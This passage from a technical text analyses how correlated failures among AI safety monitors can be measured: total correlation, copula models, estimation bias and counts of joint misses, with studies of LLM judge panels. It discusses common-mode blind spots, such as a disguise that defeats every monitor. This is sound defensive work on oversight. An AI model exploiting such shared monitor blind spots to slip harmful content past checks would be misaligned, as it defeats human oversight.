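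Panel A's O-information is negative because two misses together are much stronger evidence of the shared cause than either is alone. If one monitor in panel A misses an item, the chance that a given other monitor also misses it is 23%. If two miss it, the chance that the third does too is 87%. This extra evidence is synergy, and here it slightly outweighs the redundancy. If the shared cause affected 2% of items instead of 1%, with every miss rate still at 5%, redundancy would outweigh synergy and the O-information would be about +0.012 bits. So a negative value does not rule out common-mode failure, and panel B, which has no joint misses, also has a negative value.

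### What a low value guarantees

Total correlation does limit joint misses in one direction. To see this, take its divergence form, which has one term for each miss pattern, and merge the seven patterns other than 111 into a single outcome, "at least one monitor catches the item". By a standard result called the log-sum inequality, merging terms in this way can never increase the sum. If t is the actual joint-miss rate and t₀ is the rate that independence predicts, it follows that

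TC ≥ t log₂(t/t₀) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − t₀)).

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. The argument applies the data-processing inequality, which *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) summarizes this way: transforming data can only make two distributions harder to distinguish. In panel A the right-hand side is 0.049 bits, so the joint misses alone account for most of the total correlation of 0.054 bits.

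Above t₀, the right-hand side increases with t, so an upper limit on total correlation implies an upper limit on the joint-miss rate. In *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error*, Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2019) derive this kind of limit to bound the probability that a learning algorithm performs much worse on new data than on its training data. Their first step holds for any event and any two distributions, so it also covers the joint misses of any number of monitors.

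The limit is loose in practice. Suppose three monitors with 5% miss rates have a total correlation of 0.01 bits, compared with 0.57 bits if all three were identical. Solving the inequality numerically gives a maximum joint-miss rate of 0.31%, which is 25 times the 0.0125% expected under independence. At 0.001 bits, the maximum is still about six times the independent rate. Total correlation would have to be below 0.00007 bits to guarantee a joint-miss rate no more than twice the independent rate.

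Better mathematics would not tighten the limit much, because a shared-cause panel with a total correlation of 0.01 bits has a joint-miss rate of 0.30%, close to the limit of 0.31%. For given miss rates, total correlation is lowest when the joint entropy is highest. The maximum-entropy form that Schneidman and colleagues use implies that, for a given excess of joint misses, the joint entropy is highest when the misses are independent apart from some extra weight on 111. This is the shared-cause model, so panel A has the lowest total correlation of any three monitors with its miss rates and joint-miss rate. A given number of joint misses therefore raises total correlation least in common-mode failure, the case a developer may want it to detect.

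Simpler formulas are much weaker. The inequality has no exact solution in closed form, so Issa and colleagues also derive an approximate one, which gives a limit of about 2.5% in this example. *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) states an older and even simpler version, equivalent to

t ≤ (TC + 1) / log₂(1/t₀)

when total correlation is in bits. This gives 7.8%, which is useless, because three monitors that each miss 5% cannot jointly miss more than 5%.

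The limit also depends on the number of monitors. Ten monitors that each miss 5% of items would all miss the same item about once in ten trillion items if they were independent. If a shared cause makes all ten miss the same 1% of items, total correlation must be at least 0.35 bits, seven times the minimum for three monitors. A total correlation of 0.01 bits would limit joint misses to about 0.03% of items. But total correlation never falls when monitors are added, so large sets will rarely have such low values unless the monitors are nearly independent.

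A high total correlation does not guarantee a high joint-miss rate. Panel B's total correlation of 0.060 bits is compatible with a joint-miss rate of up to about 1.16%, but its actual rate is zero. The pair tables alone give the same maximum, because three monitors cannot all miss an item more often than any two of them do. A high value is evidence of some dependence, but that dependence may come entirely from items that two monitors miss and the third catches.

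The guarantee also has limited practical use. Calculating total correlation directly requires the frequency of every miss pattern, and the frequency of 111 is the joint-miss rate, so anyone who can do the calculation already has that rate. The inequality is useful mainly to someone who has only a published total correlation and the separate miss rates, or who can bound the dependence by some other argument.

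### The term that carries the direction

Splitting the sum into its terms shows how the panels differ. In panel A, the 111 term contributes 0.064 bits and the other seven patterns together subtract 0.010. In panel B, the 111 term contributes nothing. The three patterns with exactly two misses add 0.080 bits, the three with one miss subtract 0.061, and 000 adds 0.040. The total alone does not show which patterns were more common than independence predicts.

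The logarithm of the joint-miss ratio, log₂(t/t₀), is positive if there are more joint misses than independence predicts and negative if there are fewer. In panel A the ratio is about 80, so the logarithm is 6.3. In panel B the ratio is 0, so the logarithm is minus infinity.

Linguists use a similar quantity, pointwise mutual information, to find pairs of words that occur together unusually often. *Two Multivariate Generalizations of Pointwise Mutual Information* (Van de Cruys, 2011) extended it beyond pairs. Total correlation is the average of these logarithms over all the miss patterns, and it is never negative, although individual logarithms can be.

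The two-outcome divergence in the guarantee has no sign either, so it doesn't show whether joint misses are more or less common than expected. *On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy* (2023) writes it as a function of the ratio t/t₀ and shows that, for a fixed t, it falls as the ratio approaches 1 from below and rises again above 1. This ambiguity hardly matters for accurate monitors. With three monitors that each miss 5% of items, so few joint misses are expected that having none gives a divergence of only 0.0002 bits, and any larger value must come from an excess. The ambiguity does matter for three monitors that each miss half of all items, because having no joint misses then gives 0.19 bits.

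The joint-miss rate can't be calculated from the logarithm or the ratio without the monitors' individual miss rates. A ratio of 80 means a joint-miss rate of 1% for panel A, but 0.008% for three monitors that each miss 1% of items.

### Why a Gaussian copula loses the shared cause

An analyst who has only pairwise data might use a model to estimate the missing number. A common choice is the Gaussian copula, which *Risk contagion under regular variation and asymptotic tail independence* (2016) describes as the most famous model of its type in financial risk management. The tetrachoric correlation assumes hidden normal scores cut at a threshold, and the Gaussian copula extends this idea to a whole panel.

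In the simplest version, a single factor Z links the scores. It can be thought of as the difficulty of the item. Each monitor's score is

√ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) ε,

where ρ is the correlation between any two scores and ε is random noise that is separate for each monitor. Once Z is known, the monitors miss independently, each with the same probability c(Z). The probability that m monitors all miss is therefore the average of c(Z)ᵐ over all values of Z.

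A hidden correlation of about 0.48 reproduces panel A's pair tables exactly. The table adds monitors to the panel, keeping the 1% shared cause and the 5% miss rates, and compares the real joint-miss rate with the fitted copula's prediction.

| Monitors | Actual joint-miss rate | Copula's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.16% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| 5 | 1.00% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 0.026% |

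Chen proves that the gap must eventually grow without limit as monitors are added. As long as ρ is below 1, the noise gives every monitor some chance of catching even the hardest item, so c(Z) is below 1 for every value of Z. A number below 1 shrinks towards zero when raised to higher powers, so the copula's predicted joint miss rate, which averages these powers over Z, also shrinks towards zero. The actual rate can't fall below the 1% of items that the shared cause affects. A developer who relied on the copula would think ten monitors are nearly 40 times safer than they are.

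Such a fit requires the hidden correlation, 0.48, rather than phi, 0.19. Using phi lowers the prediction for three monitors from 0.45% to about 0.08% and makes the copula look much worse than it is. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis. Even with the right correlation, a copula fitted to 67 language models predicted too few joint errors.

Chen partly attributes the failure to the Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence, meaning that as misses become rarer, the chance that a second monitor misses an item the first one missed shrinks to zero. But that property concerns two monitors with ever lower miss rates, whereas here the miss rate stays at 5% and the number of monitors grows. The proof needs only that c(Z) is below 1. Chen's simulations support this reading. Data from a Clayton copula, which does have tail dependence, exceeded the fitted model's predictions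 by a factor of only four with 53 models, while a rare shared failure raised the factor above ten million. Chen concludes that the important ingredient is a "common-mode atom", a definite share of cases in which everything fails together.

The copula can also overestimate the rate of joint misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 harmful items, a copula fitted to the pair tables predicts that three monitors will all miss about 0.9% of the items, but the actual rate is 0.69%. With ten monitors, the prediction is about 0.15% and the actual rate is roughly 0.001%. Each monitor misses only 41% of the hard items, independently of the others, so ten monitors almost never all miss the same one. An analyst who doesn't know whether shared difficulty or a shared cause links the monitors can't tell whether the copula's estimate is too high or too low.

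The two explanations are less distinct than the proof implies, because in panels of the size that developers run, a small group of extremely hard items has nearly the same effect as a shared cause. In any model where monitors miss independently once an item's difficulty is known, the joint-miss rate approaches the share of items that every monitor is certain to miss as the panel grows. Items that each monitor misses with probability 0.99 do not count towards that limit, yet ten monitors would all miss about 90% of them.

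## Estimating joint dependence from a finite test set

To estimate total correlation, a developer runs every monitor on the same N harmful items and counts how often each miss pattern occurs. The developer then divides the counts by N and uses the results in place of the true probabilities in the formula. This "plug-in" estimate is usually too high. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the observed frequencies factorize exactly, which almost never happens by chance. So even for independent monitors, whose true total correlation is zero, the average estimate is positive.

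The size of the error follows from the errors in the separate entropies. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) writes the plug-in entropy as an average that equals the true entropy in expectation, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the observed frequencies from the true probabilities. For a variable with K possible values and N samples, that divergence averages about (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, so the plug-in entropy is too low by that amount on average.

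A single monitor has two possible results, so its entropy is too low by 1/(2N ln 2). The joint entropy of m monitors, with 2ᵐ patterns, is too low by (2ᵐ − 1)/(2N ln 2). Because total correlation subtracts the joint entropy from the separate ones, its bias is about

(2ᵐ − 1 − m) / (2N ln 2) bits.

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) does the same subtraction for two variables and connects the result to the standard chi-square test of independence. The test's degrees of freedom equal the bias (in natural-log units) multiplied by 2N. For three yes-or-no variables, the formula in Real Statistics' *Mutual independence model* gives four degrees of freedom, which matches 2³ − 1 − 3.

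The table compares the formula with the actual average bias for independent monitors. The last column gives the true total correlation if a shared cause makes every monitor miss the same 1% of items. All miss rates are 5%, and all information values are in bits.

| Monitors | Harmful items | Bias by formula | Actual bias if independent | Total correlation with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
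| 3 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 560 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.062 | 0.32 |

With three monitors, the bias is small compared with the 0.05 bits that a 1% shared failure produces. With nine, chance alone makes independent monitors look slightly more dependent than three monitors that share such a failure.

*Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (Ince, Schultz and Panzeri, 2015) explains that the formula holds only if every possible pattern occurs many times, which is why it fails for the larger panels. Nine independent monitors with 5% miss rates will show only about 48 of their 512 patterns in 1,000 items. The formula can also understate the bias. If the nine monitors each missed half the items, the bias would be about 0.41 bits, a little more than the formula gives. Only patterns that can occur count in the formula. Three identical monitors have two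 such patterns, and their estimated total correlation is slightly too low.

Only more data can fully solve the estimation problem. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) shows that, in the worst case, the plug-in entropy is reliable only if the sample is much larger than the number of patterns. In a simulation of eight neurons with 256 possible responses, Ince and colleagues found that the bias became negligible at about 32 trials per possible response. At the same ratio, a test of nine monitors would require more than 16,000 harmful items.

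The estimate of total correlation also has random error, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 bits for three monitors with a 1% shared cause in a sample of 1,000 items. This is precise enough to show that the monitors are dependent, but not to distinguish panel A (0.054 bits) from panel B (0.060 bits). The panels are easy to distinguish by their joint misses, about ten in one and none in the other.

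### Corrections and shuffled data

The oldest remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, subtracts the bias calculated by the formula from the estimate. For nine independent monitors and 1,000 items, using all 512 possible patterns in the formula gives an average corrected estimate of −0.30 bits, although total correlation cannot be negative. Many analysts count only the patterns that occur, but this removes just 0.027 of the 0.062 bits of bias.

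*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows that corrections can fail badly on sparse tables. It estimated the information that activation patterns in neural networks carry about class labels. When the number of distinct patterns was more than 0.3 times the number of samples, the Miller–Madow correction subtracted 3.7 bits on average and gave values as low as −3.2 bits. In the sparsest tables, three other corrections barely changed the estimates. Where the uncorrected estimates were most biased, they also varied least between training runs, so agreement between runs is not evidence of accuracy.

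Another option is to add a small count to every pattern. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, added half a count to each cell in a study of language-model agents playing a group guessing game. Riedl kept the tables small by splitting each variable into two bins and analyzing agents in pairs and triplets. Nine monitors have 512 possible patterns, so the same method would add 256 imaginary items to 1,000 real ones. This would raise a monitor's estimated miss rate from 5% to 14% and make independent monitors appear dependent.

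Shuffling is safer because it does not rely on a formula for the bias. The developer randomly reorders each monitor's column of 0s and 1s independently, which keeps each monitor's miss rate but removes any link between their misses. Repeating this 10,000 times gives the range of total correlations that chance alone produces. The p-value is the number of shuffles with a total correlation at least as high as the observed one, plus one, divided by the total number of shuffles plus one. Subtracting the shuffled average from the estimate also removes most of the bias, although this works best when the real dependence is weak. For the test, Ince and colleagues recommend the uncorrected estimate because corrections add variance and make real dependence harder to detect.

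In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a "harness", a set of written instructions that organizes several agents in a language-model system. They measured the total correlation among its four components: roles, instructions, rules for passing information and workflow. Over four rounds of revision, the total correlation fell from 7.53 to 6.36 nats, or from 6.66 to 5.81 after subtracting the shuffled values. (One nat is 1.44 bits.) The result concerns repetition among pieces of text, not errors, and it rests on a Gaussian approximation to numerical representations of that text.

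Shuffling across all items tests only whether the monitors are independent, and shared difficulty is usually enough to make them dependent. To see whether known differences in difficulty explain the dependence, a developer can shuffle only within groups of similar difficulty. In the earlier example of 9,000 easy and 1,000 hard items, shuffling across all items removes nearly all of the 0.089 bits of total correlation, while shuffling within the two groups leaves it almost unchanged, which shows that difficulty explains the dependence. Lee and colleagues did something similar by subtracting each task's average before measuring what the components still had in common.

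The difficulty groups must not be based on misses by the monitors being tested. If "hard" means "missed by all of them", the shuffle can't break up any joint miss, and difficulty will seem to explain them all. Human ratings or results from monitors outside the panel avoid this circularity. Difficulty still varies within coarse groups, though, and very small groups leave little to shuffle. A difficulty group can also coincide with a shared cause of failure, such as a disguise that defeats every monitor, and then the test won't detect that shared failure.

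### Near-copies and continuous scores

All these methods assume the items are independent draws, but attack datasets often contain many rewordings of a few prompts. Suppose 1,000 items consist of 50 attack families with 20 near-copies each, and each monitor gives the same verdict on every copy in a family. The data then contain only 50 independent observations, and the bias for three independent monitors is about 0.02 bits instead of 0.003. Shuffles should therefore move whole families rather than single items.

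The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. Kohli used it to give an interval of 2.07 to 2.31 around the nine-model panel's 2.18 effective votes. For near-copies, the bootstrap needs the same change, so each new sample should consist of families drawn with replacement. Resampling also adds more bias to total correlation. If the original data contain no joint misses, none of the new samples will either, and the interval for the joint-miss rate will run from zero to zero.

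Monitors that produce continuous scores have no finite table of patterns. Cheng, Hao and Carin (2020), in *Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Bounds*, break total correlation into a series of mutual information terms and estimate each from samples with a variational method. *Understanding the limitation of Total Correlation Estimation Based on Mutual Information Bounds* (2023) found that such estimators tended to have larger errors when the third mutual information term was larger, especially when the true total correlation was high.

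Nearest-neighbor estimators, which infer dependence from the distances between data points, have trouble with tied values. In five networks studied in *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, between 23% and 78% of the points were identical at the last hidden layer. The nearest-neighbor estimate was zero or close to it in all five, while two other methods gave 0.2 to 0.9 bits. Monitor scores could easily cause the same problem, because a judge that rates harm from 1 to 10 produces many ties. Dependence among scores also differs from dependence among misses, because scores may rise and fall together far above the threshold without causing any joint misses. If the system averages scores, the developer can simply count the harmful items whose average is too low to trigger a block.

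### Counting joint misses directly

The joint-miss rate avoids most of these difficulties because it is a single proportion. The observed proportion is an unbiased estimate for any number of monitors, and the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact binomial interval. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the rate at which the observed number of joint misses or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which that number or more would occur 2.5% of the time.

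If a test finds no joint misses, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit depends only on N. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the probability of seeing no joint misses in N items would be 0.999ᴺ, which falls to 5% at N = 2,995. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 harmful items without a joint miss to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Bringing the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval below that rate takes about 3,700. Near-copies weaken this result too. If the items come from 50 independent families, a test with no joint misses only puts the rate below about 6%.

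Detecting a large problem takes less data than confirming that monitors are as good as independent, which is rarely feasible. If a shared cause affects 1% of items, a test set of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected item. For three monitors with 5% miss rates, it would take about 24,000 items without a joint miss to put the joint miss rate below the 0.0125% expected under independence. For five monitors, it would take nearly 10 million.

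If every monitor succeeds on every item in a test set, the measured total correlation is zero. This is not evidence of independence, because identical copies of one monitor would give the same result. All the entropies are zero because nothing varies, and both phi and the joint-miss ratio are undefined (zero divided by zero). The test still gives an upper bound on the joint-miss rate, by the arithmetic above, as long as its items resemble those the system will face. The problem is milder when just one monitor has no misses. That monitor adds nothing to total correlation and rules out any joint miss in the sample, so the result depends on a monitor whose failures the test did not reveal.

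### What a developer can learn without labels

Once a system is in use, nobody knows which of its inputs are harmful, but disagreements between monitors still provide some information about their error rates. If two monitors disagree about 10% of items, one of them must be wrong each time, so at least one has an error rate of 5% or more.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to an alarm for inaccurate graders. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of human graders judged 25 comparisons of chatbot answers as "first is better", "second is better" or "tie". The method checks every way the 25 correct answers could be divided among these three types. No division allowed both graders to be at least 50% accurate on all three types, so at least one grader must have been below 50% on some type. The alarm cannot identify which one. It never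 raises a false alarm, provided that correct answers exist, but it can't show that graders who agree are right.

*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) uses the frequencies of the eight vote patterns that three classifiers can produce. If their errors are independent within each class, there are seven unknowns: the share of items in one class and each classifier's accuracy on each of the two classes. The vote frequencies supply seven equations, and solving them gives the accuracies without any labels, apart from an ambiguity over which class is which. If the solution contains an irrational square root, the errors were not exactly independent on that test.

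In one experiment on census data, the solution was an imaginary number, which correctly indicated that the errors were correlated. But a plausible solution does not establish independence. In another run on the same dataset, the method estimated that 211 of 1,000 items belonged to a class that contained 400. The square-root check is also too strict to be a practical warning of correlation. It failed even in a run with good estimates, because errors in a finite sample are rarely exactly uncorrelated.

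Common-mode failure is especially hard to detect without labels, because an item that every monitor misses looks like a harmless item that every monitor correctly passes. If panel A never flagged a harmless item, the method would describe the panel as three independent monitors with 4% miss rates and treat the jointly missed items as harmless.

Every joint miss is among the items that all the monitors passed, so the remedy is to label a random sample of those items. If a sample of 3,000 contains no harmful items, joint misses probably make up less than 0.1% of the items passed. But if only 1% of all traffic is harmful, the monitors could still be jointly missing nearly 10% of the harmful items.

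### A worked report for five monitors

Suppose a developer tests five monitors on 3,000 harmful items, and each monitor misses 150. The developer's report should first describe where the items came from, how many are near-duplicates, who checked the labels and how the system combines verdicts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, recommend choosing the voting method on trusted examples before applying it to new data. They also found that which voting method works better depends on whether errors are shared by most judges or concentrated in a smaller group, so the report should include a table of how many monitors missed each item.

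| Monitors that missed the item | Items observed | Items expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,416 | 2,321 |
| 1 | 510 | 611 |
| 2 | 42 | 64 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.0009 |

Each monitor's miss rate is 5% (exact 95% interval 4.2% to 5.8%). The joint-miss rate is 1% (0.7% to 1.4%), and the joint-miss ratio is 32,000. A majority vote misses 32 items, compared with about 3.5 expected under independence. The counts for all 32 patterns belong in an appendix so that others can evaluate different rules or subsets of the monitors.

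If the misses are spread evenly among the monitors, each pair has a phi of about 0.19, and Kish's formula gives 2.8 effective votes.

The plug-in total correlation is about 0.144 bits. Shuffled data average about 0.005 bits, and subtracting this gives a corrected value of about 0.14 bits. None of 10,000 shuffles comes close to the observed value, so the p-value is about 0.0001. The report should give these figures together, since a reader can't judge the raw value without knowing what chance would produce.

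The developer then checks whether difficulty explains the joint misses. For example, outside reviewers might rate 300 of the items as hard, and each monitor might have missed 60 of those 300, with all 30 joint misses among the hard items. Shuffling within the hard and easy groups would produce only about 0.1 joint misses on average. The reviewers' ratings wouldn't explain the excess, so the developer should read the 30 items to look for a common cause or wrong labels.

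Finally, the intervals must allow for near-copies among the test items. If the 3,000 items were 300 families of ten near-copies, and the 30 joint misses were all the items in three of those families, the estimate would still be 1%. But it would be based on three independent failures out of 300, so the exact interval would widen to between 0.2% and 2.9%.

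## Joint errors measured in panels of general language models

The largest measurements of joint error among language models come from general question answering, so they count wrong answers rather than missed harms. A model can err on any question, often in many different ways, whereas a monitor can miss only harmful items, and in only one way. The counts still show how far real models depart from independence and whether pairwise correlations predict how often all the models fail together.

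### Sixty-seven models on mathematics

In June 2026, Chen, whose proofs about pairwise correlation came up earlier, tested 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to a Llama model with three billion parameters. The main test used MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and a program compared each model's final answer with the answer key. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model answered (5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%).

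Chen then calculated the rate that the pairwise data would predict. A Gaussian copula with a separate tetrachoric correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs gives 2.3%. A one-factor version with a single average correlation of 0.78 gives 2.1%. A Clayton copula, which allows more joint failure in the extremes, gives 2.6%. All three predictions are no more than about half the actual rate.

The 2,211 correlations were calculated separately, and no 67 variables could have all of them at once. Chen therefore used the nearest valid set of correlations, which lowered the average from 0.78 to 0.74 and probably made the gap look slightly larger than it is.

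The gap also grows with panel size. Chen drew random subsets of the models and divided the actual rate at which every model was wrong by the rate the one-factor copula predicts. For two models the ratio is 1, because the copula is fitted to pairs. It rises steadily to 2.5 for all 67 models, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4.

The mistake mentioned earlier, using phi in place of the tetrachoric correlation, would exaggerate the gap. The average phi between the models' errors was 0.53, which would give a predicted all-wrong rate of 0.16% and a ratio of 32 instead of 2.5. Chen warns that studies of language models routinely overlook the difference between phi and the tetrachoric correlation.

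The table gives the results for all five of Chen's main tests. The last column is the actual all-wrong rate divided by the one-factor prediction, with 90% intervals.

| Test | Models | Questions | All wrong | Rate (95% interval) | Ratio to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) | 2.5 (1.7–3.4) |
| MATH-Hard | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) | 8.3 (4.5–16) |
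| Programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) | 3.1 (1.5–6.2) |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (0–3%) | – |
| Science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) | – |

The all-wrong rate was slightly lower on MATH-Hard than on MATH-500. The ratio for MATH-Hard was as high as 8.3 because the average correlation was also lower, which made the predicted rate much smaller. With the MATH-500 correlation, the ratio would be 3.3.

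### Wrong answers or wrong answer keys

If an answer key contains an error, or the grading program cannot read a correct answer, every model is marked wrong, which looks the same in the data as common-mode failure. Chen does not describe checking the 17 mathematics problems that all the models got wrong, and there is some reason to suspect the grading. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6%, which is low for such strong models on school competition problems. Before Chen corrected it, the grading program also gave wrong scores to models that wrote long answers, by 26 percentage points in one case.

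It would not take many faulty problems to remove the gap. The full Gaussian copula predicts seven or eight all-wrong problems, so if about ten of the 17 were faulty, the rest would roughly match the prediction. That is 3% of the 330 problems. (The true number would be a little higher, because removing faulty problems also lowers the correlations and therefore the prediction.)

The programming result is more reliable. Chen started with 140 competition problems and kept only the 63 for which a known correct solution passed the tests used on the models' programs. This rules out problems that no program could pass. The time limit was three times the official one, so that slow but correct Python programs would not fail. The observed all-wrong rate was still 1.7 times what the full Gaussian copula predicts, although this comparison is based on only five problems.

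Tests of monitors have the same weakness when someone has labeled a harmless item as harmful. Good monitors will all let that item through, and the test will count this as a joint miss.

### Multiple choice and free response

The science questions come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. At least one model answered each of the 130 questions correctly when they were multiple choice. Chen then removed the answer options and asked 18 models to reply in their own words. A panel of five language models judged whether each reply matched the reference answer. All 18 models were wrong on ten of the 79 questions for which Chen had a complete set of answers. In multiple-choice form, no question among those 79 was missed by every model.

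The all-wrong rate on free-response questions is 24.1% if a reply counts as right only when all five judges accept it, and 3.8% if one judge is enough. These rates exclude the other 51 questions, which were missing at least one model's answer. Those questions were harder on average, so the true rate may be higher.

Chen concludes that joint failure depends on the format of the questions, not their subject. Guessing probably explains much of the difference between formats. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, they would all be wrong on about three questions in ten million. With 18 models, they would all be wrong on 0.6% of questions. A model has almost no chance of guessing a free-response answer correctly.

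A monitor that notices nothing suspicious passes the item instead of guessing at random. Several monitors that fail to recognize the same disguise will therefore all give the same wrong verdict, as if they had no options to guess from. This makes the multiple-choice result less reassuring for monitors than it might seem, even though they choose between two verdicts.

### Nine judges on a thousand items

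The panel that Kohli tested in May 2026 made joint errors even though the models chose from fixed options. Nine models from seven developers, all released in 2024 or 2025, judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

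All nine judges were wrong on 51 items and all nine were right on 290. If their errors had been independent, at the average rate of 32.5%, all nine would have been right on about 29 items and probably would not all have been wrong on any. The average phi was 0.39, which gives the figure of 2.18 effective votes.

Kohli also simulated how accurate a majority vote would be if the judges erred independently. The simulation gave each judge separate error rates for items with low, medium and high disagreement among the human labelers, so it allowed for some shared difficulty. It predicted 94% accuracy, but the real panel reached 72% and the best single judge reached 71.8%.

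Differences in human disagreement explain only 7% of this gap, or 13.5% with ten difficulty groups instead of three. When Kohli shuffled the errors within the three groups, as described in the previous section, the average phi fell from 0.39 to 0.06. But items that divide people are not necessarily hard for language models, so another kind of difficulty may explain part of the remaining gap.

The correct labels are also open to question. Of the 51 items that all the judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset where human labelers disagreed most. On 22 of them, no label had the support of half the labelers. On average, 35% of labelers had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. Some of these errors are therefore defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Others suggest a shared bias, since about half of the 51 items involved a mistaken verdict of "contradiction", which was the correct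 label for only 16.5% of the dataset.

Agreement among all nine judges was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be from independent judges. The nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets. SNLI contains the same kind of task, AlphaNLI involves choosing which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations, and RewardBench involves choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

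| Dataset | Average phi | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the sampling temperature barely changed the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Human labelers did better by the same measure. Panels of ten that Kohli simulated by drawing from the human labels provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three sentence datasets.

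Choosing judges from different developers did not help much. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. A panel with only the best judge from each model family provided 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel of nine judges. A later section discusses the likely causes.

### Do the counts require anything beyond pairs?

Chen's results suggest that pairwise correlations miss something important about joint errors. Kohli's counts allow another test, which is to check how well a model using only the average error rate of 0.325 and the average phi of 0.391 predicts the number of items that every judge got wrong (51) and the number that every judge got right (290). Kohli did not carry out this test.

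The beta-binomial is one of the simplest models to try. It gives each item its own difficulty θ, drawn from a beta distribution, and each judge then errs on that item independently with probability θ. If the beta distribution has parameters a and b, the average error rate is a/(a + b) and the correlation between any two judges is 1/(a + b + 1). Matching the two averages gives a = 0.51 and b = 1.05. The probability that all nine judges are wrong is the average of θ⁹, which is

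[a(a + 1) … (a + 8)] / [(a + b)(a + b + 1) … (a + b + 8)] = 0.047.

This predicts 47 items that every model gets wrong, and the corresponding formula for correct answers predicts 288 that every model gets right. Both predictions are well within chance variation of the actual counts.

The table adds three other models with the same average error rate and correlation. All of them simplify by treating the judges as interchangeable, although phi for the real pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

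| Model | All nine wrong | All nine right |
|---|---|---|
| Actual count | 51 | 290 |
| Beta-binomial | 47 | 288 |
| One-factor Gaussian copula | 50 | 283 |
| Pairwise maximum entropy | 52 | 238 |
| Shared cause | 158 | 116 |

The shared-cause model behind panel A predicts three times the observed number of items that every language model gets wrong, so a shared cause of this kind can't be the main source of the correlation. The two models in which difficulty varies smoothly from item to item fit well.

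Pairwise correlations alone do not explain the good fit. All four models have exactly the same pairwise correlations, but they predict between 47 and 158 all-wrong items because they assume different shapes of dependence. The pairwise maximum-entropy model predicts the all-wrong count correctly but predicts about 50 too few all-right items, so there is some higher-order dependence, which smoothly varying item difficulty is enough to produce.

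The choice of statistical model matters more when errors are rarer. For nine monitors that each miss 5% of harmful items with the same phi of 0.391, the beta-binomial predicts a joint-miss rate of 0.27%, while the shared-cause model predicts 2.0%.

Total correlation would have helped to distinguish between these models, but neither Chen nor Kohli reports it. For nine judges with Kohli's averages, it would be about 1.6 bits under both the beta-binomial and the pairwise maximum-entropy model, and about 2.1 bits under the shared-cause model. The number of items that every judge gets wrong separates the models more clearly.

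Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, also found a smooth model adequate. They turned multiple-choice questions from a medical exam and from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, into statements that 12 or 13 models labelled true or false. A Gaussian copula fitted to pairs of models closely matched how often any given number of models erred together. They judged the fit from plots, which would not reveal a small excess of items that every model gets wrong.

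Panel size may reconcile these results with Chen's. With nine judges, the whole panel misses many moderately hard items, which makes it difficult to detect a small group of items that any number of judges would miss. The 95% interval around Kohli's 51 items runs from about 38 to 67, so ten such items could easily go unnoticed. With 67 models, a smooth range of difficulty would alone produce few items that every model gets wrong, so the same ten would stand out. Chen's mathematics problems also required free responses, while the other two studies offered two or three options. If some of Chen's answer keys are wrong, correcting them will remove part of the disagreement.

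### Getting more out of the same votes

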